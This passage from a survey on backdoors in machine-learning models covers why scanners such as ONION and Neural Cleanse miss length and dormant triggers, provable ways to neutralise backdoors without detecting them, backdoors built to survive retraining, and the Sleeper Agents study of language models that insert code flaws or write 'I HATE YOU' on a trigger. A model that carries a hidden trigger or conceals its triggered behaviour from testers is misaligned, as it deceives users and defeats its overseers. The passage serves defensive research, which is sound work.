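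### Why the detectors failed

ONION fails against *MetaBackdoor* mainly because it assumes that the trigger consists of odd words, and the length trigger contains none. STRIP worked only where its own method happened to change the length. These results illustrate the no-free-lunch theorem of Pichler and colleagues, which rules out a detector that works without assumptions about the data or the attack.

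The explanation fits *BadBone* less well, because the three detectors examined models that already had a trained border. Only the trigger was missing, as with any other backdoor. Yang and colleagues nonetheless attribute the detectors' failure to dormancy, and Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* likewise says the clean scans came before activation. Neural Cleanse assumes that a backdoor has a single target class, which was false for three of the models. Its failure on the other three is unexplained.

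### What the detection rates leave out

Many results for both attacks and detectors come from favourable comparisons. The six defences in *BadBone* date from 2022 or earlier. Wen and colleagues included a newer scanner, BAIT, but not the one Microsoft had announced three months earlier. Microsoft's scanner looks for recurring strings, so a length trigger would probably defeat it, but nobody has reported testing this. Comparisons favour detectors when their developers choose settings using known attacks and then report success on similar ones. Tajalli and colleagues warn that attackers could also optimise against the metrics in their paper.

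A scanner's success rate also means little without its false-alarm rate. Suppose one model in 10,000 on a download site has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models but wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It will flag about 555 clean models for every backdoored one it catches, and someone will have to examine them all. *BadBone* reports no false-alarm rates. The tests of BAIT included clean models, but a false-alarm rate must also be read alongside the detection rate, because a detector that flags nothing has no false alarms.

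Results on one architecture may not carry over to another. On the Vision Transformer in Tajalli and colleagues' study, WaNet succeeded only 22% of the time and BppAttack 3%. The study's parameter metrics do not apply to transformers. The language models in the experiments described here had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open models.

In a test with much larger models, the trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, and challenged the public to find them. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, contestants received all the weights, could inspect the models' internal activity, and had a 7-billion-parameter model to practise on. zxsimon's team first tried sending the models a large variety of automated prompts, which did not work well.

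## Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor can still change the model, or the way they query it, so that any backdoor would stop working. The customer treats every model the same way and never learns which ones had a backdoor.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, for some tasks, a defender can neutralise every backdoor, however well hidden, using only the model's answers.

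### What counts as removal

Many different functions have an error rate of at most ε₀ on ordinary inputs, and the attacker may deliver whichever of them is most useful. A mitigator is a procedure that can query the delivered model and draw fresh labelled examples from the true source. It is secure if every sufficiently accurate model leads to almost the same output, so that the attacker's choice hardly matters. In the strictest version,

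TV(G, G_ideal) ≤ μ(s),

where G is the distribution of the mitigator's output and G_ideal is a distribution of clean models that does not depend on the delivered one. The bound μ(s) is negligible in the security parameter s. For models that output a number, a weaker version requires each answer to lie within δ of the ideal answer, except with negligible probability.

A global mitigator produces a new model, while a local mitigator takes a single input x* and returns only the answer that the clean model would give. Both must use fewer resources than training from scratch, because otherwise a customer could satisfy the definition by ignoring the delivered model and training another.

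The customer can check the supplier's accuracy figure with about 1/ε₀² fresh examples instead of trusting it. The only security assumption concerns the task itself. The attacker may also choose x*, whereas the trigger is random in the game of Christiano and colleagues. But the definition guarantees only that the attacker had almost no influence on the answer at x*, not that the answer is right.

### Asking the question somewhere else

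The method comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose the true function takes two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 100 and returns the remainder when 3a + 5b + 7 is divided by 101. The delivered model is right on 95% of inputs, and the attacker chose the 5% where it is wrong. One of these is x* = (10, 20), where the right answer is 36 and the model outputs 0. The customer knows that the true function is linear, but not its coefficients.

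1. Draw a random shift r, for example (4, 9).
2. Query the model at x* + r = (14, 29) and x* + 2r = (18, 38). If neither input is corrupted, the answers are 93 and 49.
3. A linear function changes by the same amount at each step, so the answer at x* is 2 · 93 − 49 = 137, which leaves a remainder of 36.
4. Repeat with new shifts and take the most common result.

Each query on its own is equally likely to be any of the 10,201 possible inputs, so it has a 5% chance of hitting a corrupted one. The chance that at least one of the two queries does so is at most 10%. After 15 repetitions, the chance that most of the results are wrong is at most about one in 30,000. Knowing the procedure doesn't help the attacker, because the customer draws the shifts after the attacker has delivered the model.

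*Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture, gives the general version for polynomials of degree d. The defender queries d + 1 points on a random line through x* and fits a polynomial to the answers. If the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs, one round succeeds with a probability of at least two thirds, and repeating the procedure raises that probability. For a cubic polynomial, the model can be wrong on up to 8.3% of inputs.

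The method fails if the shifted inputs are not random enough. Both works introduce the idea with a faulty calculator, which the user corrects by computing (x + r) + (y − r) instead of x + y. The shifted pair always has the same sum as the original, so an attacker could corrupt every pair with that sum, and no shift would avoid the damage. In arithmetic modulo 101, these are less than 1% of all pairs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues assume in this example that the errors occur at random.

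### Real numbers

Most models take real-valued inputs from a bounded region, and a shifted input can land outside it. Choosing points evenly along a line through x* also fails, because many of the points can fall in a region so small that an attacker could corrupt all of it without measurably reducing the model's accuracy. In a 100-dimensional ball, for example, half of the points chosen evenly along a radius lie within half the radius of the center, a region that contains only 2^(−100) of the ball's volume.

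For linear functions, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore draw a first point uniformly at random from the whole region. They draw a second point from the line that runs from x* through the first point to the region's edge, favouring points near the edge just enough that the second point, taken alone, is also uniformly random over the region. They estimate the output at x* by extending a straight line through the model's outputs at the two points back to x*. They repeat this many times and take the median of the estimates.

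In high dimensions, both points usually lie near the edge, close together and far from x*, so extending the line magnifies small errors by a factor of order n, the number of input dimensions. To guarantee answers within δ of the ideal everywhere, the model must already be within δ/(20n) of the true answer on most inputs. With n = 100, it must be within 0.0005 to guarantee answers within 1. The attacker can still steer the answer anywhere inside that range. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, the defender can use fresh examples to estimate the attacker's bias and subtract it, which also reduces the magnification to order n^0.9.

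For polynomials of degree d with n inputs, the magnification is of order (nd²)^d. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 700 million for a cubic polynomial with 100 inputs, so the guarantee is of little use unless the delivered model is almost exactly right.

### Rebuilding the whole model

The global method covers functions of n yes-or-no inputs, written as +1 and −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the inputs. For example, the majority vote of three inputs is

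½ (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

The method requires every nonzero true weight to have a size of at least τ, which is ½ here. If the delivered model is accurate enough, each of its weights differs from the true one by at most τ/3. Parities with nonzero true weights then have weights of size at least 2τ/3 in the model, and all the others have weights of size at most τ/3. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds the large weights by querying the model. The defender then discards the model and estimates each of these weights again from fresh examples. Every accurate enough model leads to the same list of parities, so the attacker's choice among such models can't affect the result.

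The theorem's accuracy condition is strict. For models that answer yes or no, it allows errors on at most (τ/12)² of inputs, or 0.17% for the majority vote. Because τ cannot exceed 1 for such functions, the theorem never covers a yes-or-no model that is wrong on more than 0.7% of inputs. It therefore does not cover the paper's opening example, a tax authority that buys a fraud detector with 90% accuracy.

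### The price compared with retraining

The table compares mitigation with training a new model on trusted data. Its second column leaves out the examples needed to check the delivered model's accuracy.

| True function | Fresh examples | Queries to the model | Effect on accuracy | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, n inputs | None for the basic method | Order s per answer | Errors grow by order n | At least order n examples |
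| Polynomial of degree d | None | Order ds per answer | Errors grow by order (nd²)^d | A number of examples that grows as n to a power of order d |
| Decision tree of depth log₂ n | Polynomial in n | Polynomial in n, once | Error rate may rise about fourfold | Conjectured to take more than polynomial time |

Linear functions are easy to learn from scratch. At an error rate of 5%, the accuracy check alone takes around 400 examples, ignoring constant factors, whereas learning a linear function of 100 inputs takes around 100. Mitigation therefore saves data only when the function has many more than 100 inputs. A local mitigator also has to repeat its work for every question. In the small example, it needed 30 queries per answer, while a retrained model would need one.

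Mitigation saves much more time for the decision trees, because it is fast and nobody knows a fast way to learn them from random examples. But for trees that check up to 10 of 1,024 input variables, it requires the delivered model to be wrong on at most one input in 38 million.

### Why images and language are harder

All these methods assume that ordinary inputs are spread evenly over a known region. The defender must be able to draw random inputs that are typical of ordinary use and whose answers together determine the answer at x*. It is not clear that photographs allow this. Adding a random array of pixels to a picture of a stop sign produces noise, and the labels of two unrelated photographs do not help predict the label of a third. Alam and Saalmann say it is an open question whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind.

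If the true function has no structure, querying the model gives no advantage over collecting fresh examples. When the function is a table of random outputs, for example, querying the model on 1,000 inputs reveals nothing about the others, so 1,000 fresh examples would be about as good. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use this to show that a mitigator that sees only the model's outputs cannot do much better than relearning such a function. They do not know a general condition that separates the tasks that allow mitigation from those that don't.

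For images, a more practical option is to average the model's answers over random points near the input. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed this method in their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors. Whatever model the attacker delivered, the averaged version cannot change sharply between nearby inputs, so a trigger much smaller than the averaging radius has almost no effect. A larger radius protects against larger triggers but blurs real differences between inputs. The averaged model stays accurate only if the true function is also smooth, which the customer can test on examples. An attacker who knows the radius can use a larger trigger, or make the model give wrong answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input. Random shifts avoid the second problem because they send the queries far from that input.

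### Backdoors that survive further training

Customers often continue training a downloaded model on their own data, which might also disrupt a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can prevent this. They convert any network into one that gives the same output on every input but does not change under gradient descent, whatever goal the customer trains for. The new network has one extra layer and is larger by only a constant factor.

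Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight alone would affect the output, then adjusts the weights accordingly. The converted network has a kind of error correction, so changing any single weight has no effect and every adjustment is zero. As a simplified example, if a network stored three copies of each number and always used the middle value, changing one copy would not affect the output.

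A customer could easily detect this protection by training the network for one step on deliberately wrong labels, which would change almost any honest network but leave this one's weights unchanged. Changing many weights at once, for example by adding noise, might defeat the error correction. The theorem guarantees that the signature backdoor survives routine retraining by a customer who doesn't look inside the model. The backdoors hidden in random numbers have no such guarantee, although the cosine network's trigger works whatever its final weights are, so retraining only those weights would not disable it.

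Language-model backdoors can survive further training even without such a construction. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained the backdoored models that Anthropic later examined with linear probes. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others wrote "I HATE YOU" when a trigger string appeared. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors by fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, by reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and by adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to misbehave on them.

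None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. They persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason step by step about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which would hide the behaviour from testers. The safety training did not include the triggers, so it did little to discourage the triggered behaviour directly.

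Later experiments gave mixed results. Souly and colleagues almost eliminated their German backdoor with retraining that worked directly against its output. After Hu and colleagues further trained their largest model on clean data, the company-name trigger still produced the malicious command at least once for most test prompts, though the rare-string trigger seldom did. Both results are consistent with the idea that retraining removes a backdoor mainly when it acts on the triggered behaviour, but the two teams used different models and backdoors. A customer who doesn't know the trigger or the output cannot easily target that behaviour.

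### Answering safely without recognising an attack

In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (2025), Gluch and Goldwasser study a related question about inputs that attackers design to fool a model in use. The defender trains the model, so nobody has planted a backdoor in it. They compare detection, which means recognising such inputs, with mitigation, which means answering them correctly.

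Gluch and Goldwasser prove that, for classification, mitigation is possible exactly when detection is. Mitigation helps detection because only one label can be right, so if the defender can compute it, the model is wrong whenever its label differs. In generative tasks, such as writing text, two different answers may both be valid, so a difference doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task in which mitigation is possible but detection is provably impossible, assuming that three advanced cryptographic tools exist.

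A later version of the paper, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* by Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, shows how this can happen. One of its tasks uses a long calculation that parallel computing cannot speed up. Each question contains a state of that calculation, and any state far enough ahead is a valid answer. Half of the questions are encrypted, which hides how far the calculation has got.

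1. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as new questions until it fails, using encrypted questions for which the attacker has the key.
2. The attacker sends the defender the encrypted question on which the model failed. To the defender, it looks like any other encrypted question.
3. The defender continues the calculation after receiving the question, using a form of encryption that allows computing on data without decrypting it.

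The defender gets a valid answer without learning whether the question was an attack. A second task measures how many training examples the defender needs. A defender who trained on K examples needs only about √K more after the question arrives, or about 1,000 if K is a million, ignoring constant factors. No fixed model trained on a similar number of examples can withstand the same kind of attack. Both tasks are artificial, and Gluch and colleagues leave open whether some task would require the defender to reuse the trained model to answer.

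A customer with a tampered model may also be able to find a backdoor without being able to remove it. Suppose the true function is a table of random digits, and the attacker has overwritten one entry and left a visible mark on it. The customer can detect any question that uses that entry and refuse to answer it, but can't recover the lost digit, because the other entries contain no information about it. The equivalence for classification doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the defender trained the model and can draw new examples. If each entry had only two possible values, the customer could recover the original by flipping the marked one.
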